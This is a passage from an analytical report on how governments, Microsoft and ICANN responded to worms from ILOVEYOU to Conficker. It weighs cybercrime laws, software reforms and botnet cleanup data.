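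The investigators then had to find a law he had broken. The Philippines had none against hacking or spreading viruses. The closest was a 1998 statute on the fraudulent use of "access devices" such as credit cards, account numbers and passwords, which carried up to 20 years in prison. Within weeks a senior justice official ruled that it did not cover computer crimes. The Los Angeles Times' *Philippine Law Not Applicable in 'Love Bug' Case, Official Rules* described the ruling as a severe handicap for the investigators. On June 29 they recommended charges under the statute anyway, along with a charge of theft. The justice department dismissed all the charges on August 21, saying that the 1998 law did not apply and that the evidence of theft was too weak. The bureau asked to revive the case in September, and The Philippine Star's *Justice slow in catching up with Love Bug suspect* (2001) reported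 that it was still trying on the first anniversary of the outbreak.

By then the Philippines had closed the gap in its law. President Joseph Estrada signed the Electronic Commerce Act on June 14, 2000, 41 days after the worm appeared. The act, published as *Republic Act No. 8792* (Official Gazette of the Republic of the Philippines, 2000), makes it a crime to break into or interfere with a computer system, "including the introduction of computer viruses and the like". The penalty is a mandatory prison term of six months to three years, plus a fine of at least 100,000 pesos that can rise to match the damage. Prosecutors could not use the act against de Guzman, because the Philippine constitution forbids the state to punish people for acts that were not crimes when they committed them.

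Six weeks is very fast for a national law, and it was possible because Congress already had a bill. Cutler (2000), in *Philippines / Cyber Law*, a Voice of America report from that August, says that legislators had received the bill four years earlier and neglected it, partly because they did not understand it. So the outbreak probably caused the bill to pass when it did. This matches the pattern Kingdon described, including the loose fit between the solution and the problem. Most of the Act gives legal force to electronic documents and signatures, two sections deal with shipping papers, and one paragraph covers hacking and viruses. Cutler does not say whether that paragraph was in the bill before May, so her report does not show whether the worm influenced the law's content as well as its timing. A Philippine lawyer told her that the new Act was already out of date.

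A full cybercrime law took another twelve years. President Benigno Aquino III signed the Cybercrime Prevention Act on September 12, 2012, and it modified the hacking paragraph of 2000 (Senate of the Philippines, *Republic Act No. 10175*, 2012). One likely reason for the delay is that after June 2000 the Philippines could prosecute anyone who did what de Guzman had done, which removed the embarrassment and left nobody with an urgent reason to demand more.

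### Did the worm produce the Convention on Cybercrime?

De Guzman's case also exposed an international problem. Countries normally extradite a suspect only if the act is a crime in both places, so a country without a hacking law can shelter people who attack computers elsewhere. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime addresses this by requiring its members to outlaw a common list of computer offences and help with one another's investigations. It opened for signature in Budapest on November 23, 2001, eighteen months after the worm, but the timing alone does not show that the worm led to the convention.

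The ILOVEYOU outbreak could not have prompted the treaty. The Council of Europe's *Milestones*, a timeline of the treaty, dates the decision to negotiate to 1997, before the Melissa outbreak. The Council published a draft on April 27, 2000, a week before ILOVEYOU, and it already contained offences of damaging data and disrupting computer systems. At most, ILOVEYOU gave the negotiators a famous example and made the subject easier to explain to ministers.

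The worm did not make governments hurry to join the Convention on Cybercrime. The Convention came into force in July 2004 and had eleven parties by the end of 2005. The United States joined in 2006 and the Philippines only in 2018. As of June 2, 2026, there were 82 parties, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). The treaty has also influenced countries outside it. By December 2025, the Council of Europe counted 134 states whose criminal law largely matched the treaty's list of offences, up from 70 in its 2013 count. That growth came more than a decade after the worm, and the Council attributes part of it to an office in Bucharest that has helped governments write such laws since 2014. Years of paid work on legislation seem to have done more than the worm to close the legal gap that the worm made famous.

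On December 24, 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a second treaty, the Convention against Cybercrime, which Russia had first pushed for. The Philippines signed it on October 25, 2025, the day it opened for signature in Hanoi. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counts 96 signatories, not including the United States, but only three of the 40 ratifications it needs to take effect. The three are from Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. Governments have not agreed on rules of procedure for the convention's meetings. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, trace the deadlock mainly to a dispute over how far outside groups may take part.

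### Punishing authors or changing the software

All these laws act on the people who write worms, but Microsoft changed its software. In June 2000 it released a security update for Outlook that stopped users from opening types of attachment that could run as programs. Outlook also began to ask the user's permission before another program could read the address book or send mail. A copy of ILOVEYOU could still arrive, but it would have had great difficulty going any further, regardless of who wrote it or what the law was in their country.

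The update interfered with legitimate programs that used the address book, and existing customers had to choose to install it. A CERT summary on the Linux news site LWN shows that a variant of the worm had been spreading for several weeks in November 2000, so many machines were still vulnerable to the same trick. Microsoft built the protections into the next version of Outlook, which reached people who would never have installed the update. The company's broader security overhaul came only after further worms.

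How much the criminal laws deterred people is hard to judge, because attacks that people decide against leave no trace. Alex Magno, a political scientist at the University of the Philippines, told Cutler that the new Act would discourage hackers at least for a while. The evidence from the outbreak is not encouraging. Smith had pleaded guilty only five months earlier to releasing Melissa, yet at least a dozen people or groups may have released versions of ILOVEYOU while it was front-page news. By August, de Guzman had received several job offers, including one from Silicon Valley. There are good reasons to punish people who do this kind of damage, but punishment comes only after the worm has been released, and only if the police can find someone responsible.

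### The four questions for ILOVEYOU

The measures do very differently on the four questions. May 2005 is the five-year mark.

| What was adopted | Binding or funded? | Did it address the cause? | Still operating in May 2005? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippine hacking clause, 2000 | Binding | Barely, through deterrence | Yes, with changes in 2012 |
| Convention on Cybercrime, 2001 | Binding on its parties | Barely, and the worm did not start it | Yes, but with few parties |
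| Yearly security evaluations of US agencies, 2000 | Binding on agencies | In part | Yes, under a 2002 successor law |
| Outlook update, 2000 | Voluntary | Yes | Yes, as part of later versions |

The Philippine clause is the clearest case so far of an outbreak leading to a binding law, and the law lasted. If it had been in force on May 3, de Guzman might have faced up to three years in prison, but the worm would have spread just as far unless the threat had deterred its author. The Outlook update is the only measure on the list that would clearly have made the outbreak much smaller. No government required it, and Microsoft could still decide how safe to make its next product.

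## Code Red, Slammer, Blaster and Sasser, 2001–2004

The Outlook update protected people from worms that arrived as attachments. Most of the big worms of the next four years spread without anyone opening anything, by exploiting flaws in Microsoft programs that accept network connections. Microsoft had patched the main flaw before each of the four worms in this section's title struck, but many owners had not installed the patch. The outbreaks pushed Microsoft to change how it wrote, shipped and repaired software, while the US government decided during the same years not to regulate.

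### Code Red and Nimda, 2001

On June 18, 2001, the security firm eEye announced a flaw in Microsoft's web server program. Microsoft released a patch eight days later. The first version of Code Red appeared on July 12, but it spread slowly because its author had mistakenly made every copy try the same list of addresses. A corrected version started spreading on July 19, when the patch had been available for 23 days. Moore, Shannon and Brown, in *Code-Red*, counted more than 359,000 infected machines in under 14 hours. They cite an estimate that Code Red and a successor cost $2.6 billion. That estimate deserves as much caution as the figures for ILOVEYOU.

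Many of the victims probably did not know they were running a web server. The number of active infections rose sharply at about 8 a.m. local time and fell in the evening, as people switched off their office computers. People usually leave a computer on overnight if they know it is hosting a website. Some of the most heavily infected networks belonged to Microsoft.

To measure how quickly owners patched their machines, the researchers also checked a random 10,000 of the infected machines every day from July 24 to August 28. In the last week of July the number of patched machines grew by only about 1.5% a day, despite unprecedented news coverage and expert warnings that the worm would start spreading again on August 1. It did, and reached about 275,000 addresses that day. The patched share rose quickly only after that, from 32% to 64%. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a warning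 shot will change behaviour, because these owners had already been hit once and had been warned of the date of the next attack.

Nimda followed in September. It spread by e-mail, shared folders and infected web pages, and by attacking web servers directly. The White House later put its reach at 86,000 computers, far fewer than Code Red's. But Lemos reports in *Slammed And Blasted A Decade Ago, Microsoft Got Serious About Security* that it was hard to remove, which meant more and longer support calls for Microsoft.

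### Slammer, January 2003

Slammer began spreading just before 5:30 a.m. UTC on Saturday, January 25, 2003. It used a flaw in Microsoft's database program, SQL Server, that Microsoft had patched six months earlier. David Litchfield, who discovered the flaw, estimated that fewer than one in ten users had installed the patch.

Slammer was small enough to fit into a single packet of data, which an infected machine could send out as fast as its connection allowed, whereas Code Red had to wait for an answer from each address it tried. Moore, Paxson and colleagues estimate in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that each copy of Slammer tried about 4,000 addresses a second in the early phase.

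Moore, Paxson and colleagues' first report on the outbreak, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, give or take a second. If the worm started on one machine and kept spreading at that rate, the number infected after *t* seconds would be 2^(*t*/8.5). Reaching 75,000 machines would take log₂(75,000), or about 16.2, doublings, which is about 138 seconds.

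| Time since release | Infected machines, if doubling continues |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 12 |
| 1 minute | 130 |
| 1 minute 30 seconds | 1,500 |
| 2 minutes | 18,000 |
| 2 minutes 18 seconds | 75,000 |

Nobody could have responded in time to stop Slammer from spreading. After a minute the worm was on about 130 machines, too few for most network operators to notice. Anyone who did notice would have had less than 80 seconds to work out what was happening, choose a way to block it and persuade networks on several continents to do the same. During the ILOVEYOU outbreak, the FBI's warning centre had needed two hours to confirm a report. Many sites started blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour. This relieved their networks but didn't limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected.

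Code Red doubled about every 37 minutes, so by the same arithmetic it would have taken a little over 11 hours to reach 359,000 machines. The actual time was close to that, which gave people most of a day to act.

Slammer spread more slowly than the table suggests. The formula assumes that copies never run out of new victims and can always send at full speed. In a standard epidemic model that accounts for the shrinking supply of victims, Slammer would have reached 90% of 75,000 machines in about 2 minutes 45 seconds. It actually took up to ten minutes, mainly because the copies were competing for bandwidth. Their combined output levelled off after about three minutes at 55 million attempts a second. At the early average rate, 75,000 copies would have made 300 million a second, so congestion was holding them to less than a fifth of that. This delayed the worm by several minutes, but defenders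 would have needed a delay of hours.

Moore and colleagues counted 74,856 addresses infected by Slammer in the first half hour, and consider that a minimum. The worm carried no instructions to damage anything, but its traffic disrupted some of Bank of America's cash machines and the data-entry terminals of an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington, and airlines cancelled flights. They pointed out that a worm that stopped spreading after ten minutes could have remained unnoticed on many of those machines and done harm later. They concluded that defences against worms had to be automatic. CERT and the other response teams relied on people warning each other, and Slammer spread too fast for that.

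### Blaster and Sasser, 2003–2004

Blaster appeared on August 11, 2003. It used a flaw in Windows itself, so it reached home and office computers as well as servers. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw on July 16, less than four weeks earlier. At first the number of infections doubled about every nine minutes.

Estimates of how many computers Blaster infected vary widely. Lemos reports Microsoft's figures of about 10 million in the first few months and more than 25 million after a year and a half. Instruments that monitored an unused part of the internet recorded about 106,000 infected addresses on the busiest day. One address can represent a whole office, and Microsoft counted machines over many months, but these differences may not explain such a large gap. The cost to some victims is clearer, since 19 research universities in one survey spent an average of almost $300,000 each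 recovering from Blaster and its variants.

Sasser appeared at the end of April 2004 and also spread through a flaw in Windows without any action by the user. Microsoft had patched the flaw about two and a half weeks earlier. Estimates of how many machines Sasser infected vary too widely to be of much use. German police arrested the worm's author, an 18-year-old student, about a week after it appeared, after people who knew him had asked Microsoft about a reward.

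### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft already had people who knew how to make its products safer. Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), a collection of staff recollections, includes the engineer Michael Howard's account of a small group that was helping individual product teams with security in 2001. The group could not meet the demand and kept getting the same questions, so Howard and a colleague wrote a book of answers. Code Red and Nimda arrived while they were writing it. Howard says the worms made the book better and prompted other teams to think about automatic defences. In December he explained security flaws to Bill Gates, the company's chairman, at a two-hour meeting and gave him a copy of the book.

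On January 15, 2002, Gates sent all employees a memo on "Trustworthy Computing", which The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed in full. When Microsoft had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, he wrote, "we need to choose security." He cited the change to Outlook as an example of the right approach. The Register thought this a poor example, because Microsoft had made the change only after years of public humiliation.

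Microsoft then stopped most work on Windows so that its programmers could look for flaws. It said it ordered more than 11,000 engineers to halt development for 10 weeks of security work. Lemos gives a lower figure of nearly 8,500 developers trained, and reports that Microsoft estimated the cost at about $100 million. After Slammer, the company also stopped development of the next version of SQL Server while the team searched its code.

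In October 2003, two months after Blaster, Microsoft began to release most patches on one fixed day each month. Until then, patches had arrived unpredictably, so companies that wanted to test them before installing them could not plan the work. Monthly releases did not help people who ignored patches altogether, but software that downloaded and installed updates automatically did.

Blaster also led Microsoft to change Windows XP, then the current version for home users. Windows XP included a firewall, a program that blocks connections the user has not requested, but Microsoft had left it switched off, and many people never knew they had it. Three days after Blaster appeared, *Microsoft to Change Windows XP Firewall Defaults in Wake of Blaster* (Bekker, 2003) reported that the company would switch it on for new copies. Existing users got the change through Service Pack 2, a free update released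 to computer makers on August 6, 2004 (Microsoft, 2004). eWeek's *Microsoft to Roll Out XP SP2 in August* called the firewall the biggest change in what was almost entirely a security update. Microsoft had planned to release the update in 2003, but postponed it in the month that Blaster struck.

The last reform, less visible than the others, was Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle, which the company formalised in January 2004, according to a timeline in eWeek. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes the process. Each product team got a security adviser when it started planning. At the design stage, the team listed, for each component, what an attacker might want from it, how they could reach it, and what would stop them. Programmers then ran tools that scanned the code for known kinds of mistake, and fed the program malformed data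 to see whether it failed safely. Before release, a central team that had not built the product reviewed it. The process was becoming compulsory for nearly everything that connected to a network or handled personal data, and the engineers concerned had to take security training every year.

### The commercial pressure

No law required Microsoft to do any of this. Worms had partly removed the obstacle that Slayton and Clarke described by showing buyers how insecure a product was. A company whose web servers had gone down twice in one summer had learned how weak Microsoft's security was, and it could buy a web server elsewhere. Cherry (2001) notes in *Get Secure, Stay Secure* that a senior analyst at Gartner, a firm that advises companies on technology, had recommended considering such a switch.

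Gates was frank about the business reasons in his memo. Microsoft was trying to persuade companies to build online services on its new .NET software, and he warned that "all those great features won't matter unless customers trust our software." He also worried that a flaw in one product would damage customers' opinion of the whole company.

Microsoft also paid for part of the clean-up through its support lines. During Blaster, it took programmers off their normal work and trained them to help customers by telephone. Tim Rains, a member of the response team, told Lemos that Slammer had already made the company more serious but that Blaster "was the turning point for us".

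The worms were not the only cause. Gates also mentioned the attacks of September 11, 2001, and *A Look at Windows .NET Server Security* (Thurrott, 2002) traces the initiative to an executive's reaction to an embarrassing flaw in late 2001 that no major worm had used. Even so, the evidence that outbreaks drove the reforms is stronger here than for most of the laws in earlier sections. Microsoft announced the firewall change within days of the worm that the firewall would have stopped, and the people involved give the worms as the reason. They had an interest in making their employer look good, but their account is not especially flattering, since the company acts only after repeated embarrassment. The sequence also resembles Kingdon's policy window, with Howard's group as the specialists who had a proposal ready.

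### Did the reforms work?

Early results were poor. Thurrott noted that Microsoft had issued 48 security bulletins in 2002 by mid-September and was on course to beat its annual record of 60. An increase is roughly what one would expect when thousands of people start looking for flaws. Blaster is harder to excuse, because the flaw it used was also present in Windows Server 2003, the first version of Windows to go through the new reviews.

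The later numbers are better. Microsoft reported 40 serious bulletins for Windows 2000 Server in its first 320 days on sale, and nine for Windows Server 2003 over the same length of time. Lipner and Howard add that the new web server had needed one bulletin in two years, for a component that was off by default. But Microsoft was counting its own bulletins, and Lipner and Howard called it premature to make conclusive claims. Litchfield, a more independent source, looked at SQL Server 2005, whose development Slammer had interrupted. He wrote that its first major flaw came to light more than three years after its release.

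The firewall's effect is hard to separate from that of the rest of Service Pack 2. eWeek's *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming* reports that Microsoft found few Blaster or Sasser infections on updated machines and gave the firewall much of the credit. But the update also contained the patches for both flaws. We can be more confident about what the firewall would have done before the outbreaks. eWeek's *Windows XP SP2* argues that the old firewall would have protected Windows XP users from Nimda, Blaster and Sasser if they had switched it on. This is right for Blaster and Sasser, which arrived through connections that a firewall blocks, but doubtful for Nimda, which could also arrive by e-mail.

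A longer trend supports the same conclusion. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study for the research organisation GovAI, Halstead and Righetti (2026) find that individual hackers regularly launched worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems between 1998 and 2005. After that, improved security made such attacks much harder, and states carried out the major ones of recent years. If this is right, a student working alone could no longer expect to disrupt computers all over the world.

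Better security is probably not the whole explanation. By the middle of the decade, people with the skill to write a worm could earn money by renting out infected machines, and publicity was bad for that business. Some worm authors had also gone to prison. Microsoft's reforms cannot explain the change in what attackers wanted, but they help explain why the old kind of worm stopped working. Flaws that attackers could exploit without any action by the user became much less useful once most home computers refused unexpected connections and installed patches automatically.

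### The government leaves it to the market

The White House published *The National Strategy to Secure Cyberspace* in February 2003, about three weeks after Slammer. It had released a draft the previous September, so Slammer can have had little influence on the policy. The administration used Code Red and Nimda as warnings of what organised attackers might do. It said Code Red had infected 150,000 machines, less than half the number researchers had counted.

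The policy was that "federal regulation will not become a primary means of securing cyberspace." The administration expected the market to provide the main pressure to improve security. It argued that if rules told every company how to set up its systems, companies would do no more than the rules required, technology would soon make the rules outdated and, worse, companies might end up with the same weaknesses. The last argument is a good one, since worms spread so well partly because so many machines ran the same software. But it applies to detailed rules for users much more than to a simple duty on software makers, such as shipping products with unneeded features switched off.

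The strategy also relied heavily on awareness and voluntary effort, and left each American to protect "the part that they own". The survey of patching after Code Red had already shown that awareness achieved little in the week before a predicted attack. Yet the administration accepted that government had a role where a "tragedy of the commons" was possible, meaning that people acting in their own interest damage something they share. Worms are a clear case, because a home user who ignores a patch puts strangers at risk and may notice nothing.

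### Representative Putnam's draft bill

Some members of Congress wanted to go further. eWeek's *Lawmakers Drafting IT Security Requirements* reported that Adam Putnam, a Florida Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on technology and information policy, told companies in 2003 to "get their house in order". He drafted the Corporate Information Security Accountability Act. It set no technical standards but would have required publicly traded companies to assess their security risks every year and report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what such companies tell investors. Shareholders and directors could then have put pressure on careless companies.

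Putnam undermined his own threat less than three months after Blaster. In a letter to an industry association on October 30, 2003, he wrote that he would prefer to avoid legislation and had set up a working group to study the draft and possible alternatives, according to Nextgov's *Putnam seeks industry emphasis on info security* (2003). By late November, corporate America had "managed to thwart momentum" for a reporting law that year, as Carlson put it in *Industry May Favor FTC for Reporting Cyber-Security Plans* (2003). Companies objected that the SEC knew little about computer security, and that reports would be expensive and create legal liability without making anyone safer. One security vendor, Entrust, argued that businesses would not act without a legal incentive, though it stood to sell more products if they acted.

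The bill never went before the House, but eWeek's *Ready?* reported that the bill's proposals were circulating in the working group. That September, The CIP Report (2004) credited the group with a draft set of measures companies could use to assess their security. The SEC did not adopt a binding rule on cybersecurity disclosure for publicly traded companies until 2023.

Downs's cycle describes this episode well. Lawmakers were alarmed, industry explained what action would cost, and the proposal was scaled back. Two of the three conditions Kingdon thought necessary were in place, since a draft existed and a serious outbreak had just happened. The third, political support, was missing because the White House had already ruled out regulation as its main tool and the bill's author hoped not to need the bill.

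### Binding rules for power companies

Electricity companies did get binding rules, but more because of a blackout than because of the worms. In January 2003, Slammer reached the network of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio and disabled a safety display for almost five hours. The reactor was already shut down, so the incident endangered nobody. On August 13 of that year, the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), an industry body, adopted its first broad cybersecurity standard. The standard was temporary, and NERC had no legal power to fine a company that ignored it.

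The next day, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. Blaster had been spreading for three days, and some people suspected a connection. Joint American and Canadian investigators found no evidence that a worm had played a significant part. They blamed overgrown trees that touched power lines, and failures at an Ohio utility whose operators hadn't noticed that their alarm software had stopped working.

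The investigators recommended making reliability standards for the grid compulsory. Bills to do this had been before Congress for several years. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 gave the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission the power to approve and enforce such standards, and its definition of a reliable grid included protection from cyberattacks. The commission approved the first eight binding cybersecurity standards in January 2008, almost four and a half years after the blackout.

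So the most durable public rule of the period came from an event that no attacker caused, through a law mainly about keeping the electricity supply reliable.

### The four questions for Microsoft and for the government

Microsoft adopted and paid for a development process, security reviews, monthly patches and a firewall that was on by default. Its engineers had to follow the process, but the company could have dropped it at any time. Most of these measures addressed the cause. Blaster would have infected far fewer computers if the Windows XP firewall had been on by default on August 10, 2003. The firewall would not have done much to stop Slammer, which infected machines running database software, but a review of SQL Server before its release might have. The measures also lasted. Microsoft was still using the development process in 2022, after extending it to cloud services and AI, and it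 still releases patches monthly.

*The US government.* The 2003 strategy did not bind private companies, and Putnam's draft bill never became law. The administration asked Congress for 64% more money to protect federal computers in 2003, but neither that money nor Putnam's bill would have helped the home users who suffered most from Blaster. The power standards were binding and, with revisions, were still in force five years after their approval in 2008. They can keep a worm from moving through a power company's control systems, but they address the cause only in part because they apply to the companies that run the grid, not to software makers. Federal policy set no such standards for software makers after either the Morris worm or Sasser.

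## Conficker, 2008 onwards

Conficker was a serious test of Microsoft's reforms. On October 23, 2008, the company released a patch for a flaw that let an attacker take over a Windows computer through the network, without any action by the user. Attackers were already using the flaw, so Microsoft did not wait for its next monthly release. Conficker appeared four weeks later and still infected millions of computers. It did far less harm than experts feared, but it produced six years of data on how slowly people clean up infected machines.

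### Why a patch was not enough

The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study that the Department of Homeland Security paid for, is the fullest account of the outbreak. For most of November 20, 2008, sensors at the research institute SRI International detected about 3,000 infected computers an hour trying to break in. By 9 a.m. the next day, they were detecting 115,000 an hour.

The security firm Qualys estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. Many of these ran pirated copies. Microsoft offered security updates for pirated copies too, but some owners avoided its update service.

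A second version, released on December 29, spread through USB sticks and shared folders with weak passwords as well as through the flaw. An employee who plugged in an old stick could reinfect a company's whole network after it had been cleaned. Conficker infected computers in the British, French and German armed forces, as well as some hospital equipment. It also switched off many anti-virus programs and Windows' automatic updates, one of the main protections that Microsoft had introduced after the earlier worms.

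### A new list of addresses every day

Conficker was designed to build a botnet, and a botnet's controllers need a way to send it orders. Earlier botnets mostly contacted a few dozen fixed web addresses, which defenders had learned to block. Conficker contained a formula that produced 250 new addresses every day. Each infected machine generated the day's list and tried to contact the addresses on it. The controllers could generate the same list, register one address and leave new instructions there. The machines accepted only instructions that carried the controllers' cryptographic signature, so a defender who registered an address could see which machines contacted it but could not instruct them to delete the worm.

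Researchers soon worked out the formula and could then predict the lists too. But they had to block every address on every list, because the controllers needed only one. The security firm FireEye had tried the same approach against a spam botnet called Srizbi in November 2008. FireEye kept the controllers out for about two weeks, until it could no longer afford to register the addresses and the controllers took the botnet back. So when Conficker arrived, specialists had a solution ready, as Kingdon would expect, but no way to pay for it.

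### The Conficker Working Group

By January 2009 the company Support Intelligence was registering 500 addresses a day, at first with its own money. On January 28 one of its researchers asked for help from ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, according to ICANN's own account, *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010). Registries, the organisations that run endings such as .com or .cn, could block addresses in bulk. Several of them met ICANN, Microsoft, the FBI and security researchers in Atlanta on February 3, at an event ICANN had already planned. The registries volunteered to block Conficker's addresses, and ICANN waived its fees. The Chinese registry, which the organisers had expected to be difficult, agreed soon after a public holiday.

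Microsoft announced the partnership on February 12 and offered $250,000 for information leading to the author's arrest. The partnership, which became known as the Conficker Working Group, had no formal structure. Many members had full-time jobs and did the work at night and on weekends. The group directed the blocked addresses to servers called sinkholes, which recorded every infected machine that tried to make contact.

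The worm's author responded within weeks. A third major version, Conficker C, was programmed to start choosing on April 1 from 50,000 addresses a day, spread over more than 100 domain endings, most of them national. The group had less than three weeks to persuade registries worldwide to help. Some wanted a court order first, and one accused ICANN of threatening it, but the vast majority cooperated. The group also had to check for addresses that already belonged to somebody. The list for March 13 included one owned by Southwest Airlines, which redirected it before millions of infected machines could swamp its website.

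With the longer list, each machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 addresses a day, so a drawback for the controllers was that a single unblocked address would have reached only about 1% of the machines that day. But machines with version C could also pass updates directly to one another, which blocking addresses did not prevent.

The other weakness was human error. The group had to block 250 addresses a day, more than 7,000 in March alone. It missed two or three, which let the controllers upgrade nearly a million machines to version C.

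### How the group judged itself

The Rendon Group interviewed 15 members of the Working Group, who also reviewed a draft, so its study is largely the Working Group's self-assessment. All but one said the Working Group had at least partly succeeded in slowing the worm and preventing a major attack. The controllers never sent new instructions to the millions of machines that still had the first two versions. It is less clear how much harm this prevented. According to the study, the worm's author "did not seem to have tried his or her hardest", and several members thought a determined author would have found a gap.

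The members were much harsher about the effort to clean up infected machines, which one called an "absolute failure". A year after the outbreak, between five and thirteen million computers were still infected with one of the first two versions. Some members thought the group should have worked with internet providers on the cleanup from the start, while one thought it was never possible. The group was also unprepared for how long the work would last. Members recommended paying a few full-time staff, at most five, to support the volunteers.

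Governments contributed little. One member of the group described their part as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge". That is slightly unfair, because the US government funded the SRI researchers who analysed the worm. US-CERT, the federal incident response team, did not join the group's mailing list until mid-March. Members complained that officials took information without giving any back, and that some presented the group's research in classified briefings without credit. In late May President Obama criticised the government's "disorganized response to Conficker" in a speech on cybersecurity.

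The members disagreed about what governments should have done instead. Some wanted money and better communication from them, while others thought companies were more capable, or feared that a leading role for the US government would politicise international cooperation. They agreed that the police should be responsible for finding the worm's author, who was still unidentified when the study appeared.

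### The alarm before April 1

Version C's start date, April 1, drew alarmed press coverage. CBS News' *The Conficker Worm*, the text of a *60 Minutes* report, said the worm might receive instructions that day that "could disrupt the entire Internet". The New York Times wrote of an "unthinkable disaster". The Los Angeles Times' *April 1 damage from Conficker worm not likely to catch up* (2009) described thousands of worried Twitter messages on March 31, including one from a woman who planned to stay offline for the rest of the week.

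Experts had not predicted a disaster. Hypponen (2009), of the security firm F-Secure, wrote a list of questions and answers that the Working Group gave to journalists. He said that a major event was unlikely, but he expected media hype because it had accompanied widespread worms and viruses with a trigger date since 1992. On the day, Microsoft's *April 1, 2009 and Conficker* (2009) reported no new malicious activity.

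The backlash was immediate, and a columnist in ABC News' *Conficker Worm Is Much Ado About Nothing* asked why anyone should spend more money on such threats. About a week later, the controllers used version C's direct connections to install a program that sent spam and another that frightened people into buying fake anti-virus software. In Thomson's (2009) *Conficker frenzy 'exposed media ignorance'*, the security writer Bruce Schneier said that the media had forgotten the story by then and that people might ignore future warnings. He slightly exaggerated the media's loss of interest, since CBS News' *'Conficker' Continues To Confound* promoted a television report on the new activity that same week.

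Downs expected the cost of a solution to discourage people, but interest in Conficker collapsed because a date had passed, although the danger remained. Schneier explained in *How the Great Conficker Panic Hacked into Human Credulity* that a specific threat with a specific date is easy to imagine and so seems more likely. This made the alarm spread quickly, but it also gave people an obvious moment to stop worrying.

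The alarm may have done some good. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Is the Conficker scare over?*, a vice president at the anti-virus company Symantec said the attention had prompted most of the defensive work. *Conficker's Real Lesson* quotes a researcher at another security firm who thought the coverage had reduced the risk. Both companies sold security products, and neither man offered figures.

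### Six years of cleanup

The best evidence on what happened after the public lost interest comes from the Working Group's sinkholes. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used sinkhole records for 62 countries, from February 2009 to September 2014, to test whether national anti-botnet centres sped up the cleanup. These centres collect data on infected machines, pass it to internet providers so that they can warn customers, and help people remove the infection. Conficker suited the question because its controllers had abandoned it, so any decline came from repairs or from people replacing their machines.

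The sinkholes recorded internet addresses, and the number of addresses is a poor measure of the number of infected machines. German providers typically gave a customer a new address every day, while a Dutch customer might keep one for months, so a weekly count would have greatly overstated infections in Germany. The researchers averaged the number of addresses seen per hour, which missed machines that were switched off but allowed a fair comparison of trends. They also removed sudden drops caused by sinkhole failures and divided each country's count by its number of broadband subscribers.

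They then fitted a curve to each country's figures. Before the peak, the number of infected machines at time *t* followed

bots(*t*) = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

where *r* is the growth rate, *K* is the level at which growth would level off, and *t*₀ is the midpoint of the growth. After the peak it followed

bots(*t*) = *H* × e^(−γ(*t* − *t*ₚ))

where *H* is the height of the peak, *t*ₚ is its date and γ is the rate of decline. The second formula means that the botnet shrank by the same percentage every week. The curves fitted the data closely in all 62 countries.

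In the median country the decay rate γ was 0.009 a week, so the number of infections fell by about 37% a year (1 − e^(−0.009 × 52)). At that rate, it takes nearly a year and a half to halve the number and almost five years to cut it by 90%. Infections in most countries peaked around the end of 2010, more than two years after the patch and about 20 months after the April alarm, so any repairs the alarm prompted were too few to stop the worm from growing. Nearly a million machines still had Conficker at the end of the study.

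The anti-botnet centres made no visible difference to how quickly countries cleaned up. An international survey had listed six countries with such programmes in 2011: Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. A test comparing cleanup rates in countries with and without centres gave a p-value of 0.54, which means that if the centres had no effect, a difference at least as large would occur by chance about 54% of the time.

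One group had so few countries that the test could easily have missed a modest benefit. The German centre opened in 2010, and its staff said that much of the country's response to Conficker came earlier. But the researchers ruled out the explanation that the infections were in places the centres did not reach, because in nearly all these countries most infected machines were on the networks of ordinary internet providers. People involved in the German and Dutch programmes said that providers had received the Conficker data. The providers may have ignored it because the botnet no longer seemed dangerous.

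If so, they were probably wrong, because about 15% of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a newer and more serious botnet, also appeared in the Conficker records. The overlap was 6% when the researchers compared the lists day by day, which is still high for two infections that each affected a small share of users. Two North American providers that did warn their customers told the researchers that some ignored repeated notices and others were soon reinfected.

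National differences in the size of the outbreak were easier to explain. The researchers compared peak infections per user of Windows XP or Vista, the main vulnerable versions, with each country's software piracy rate and level of technological development. Countries with high piracy rates had peaks about 5.5 times as high as those with low rates at the same level of development. Countries with low development had peaks about 2.2 times as high as those with high development at the same piracy rate. Together the two measures accounted for 78% of the variation. Piracy could matter because people with unlicensed copies often turn off automatic updates for fear of losing the software, although a correlation between countries cannot prove this.

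These measures explain how bad the outbreak got but not how quickly each country recovered. Cleanup speed was only weakly related to how fast people replaced Windows XP and Vista, and in many countries Conficker disappeared more slowly than those systems did. People with infected machines seem to have been less likely than average to upgrade, and most efforts to help them seem not to have reached them. The researchers recommended making automatic updates the default for everyone, including people with pirated copies.

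### A procedure for emergencies

The most lasting result of the Working Group was a change in ICANN's procedures. Registries' contracts restricted them from registering addresses for themselves, so they risked breaching them by blocking Conficker. In early 2009 ICANN gave the registries verbal permission. On October 1 it introduced a formal process for registries to request temporary exemptions from their contracts during security emergencies. ICANN's *Expedited Registry Security Request Process Posted* (2009) says that Conficker was the reason for the new process.

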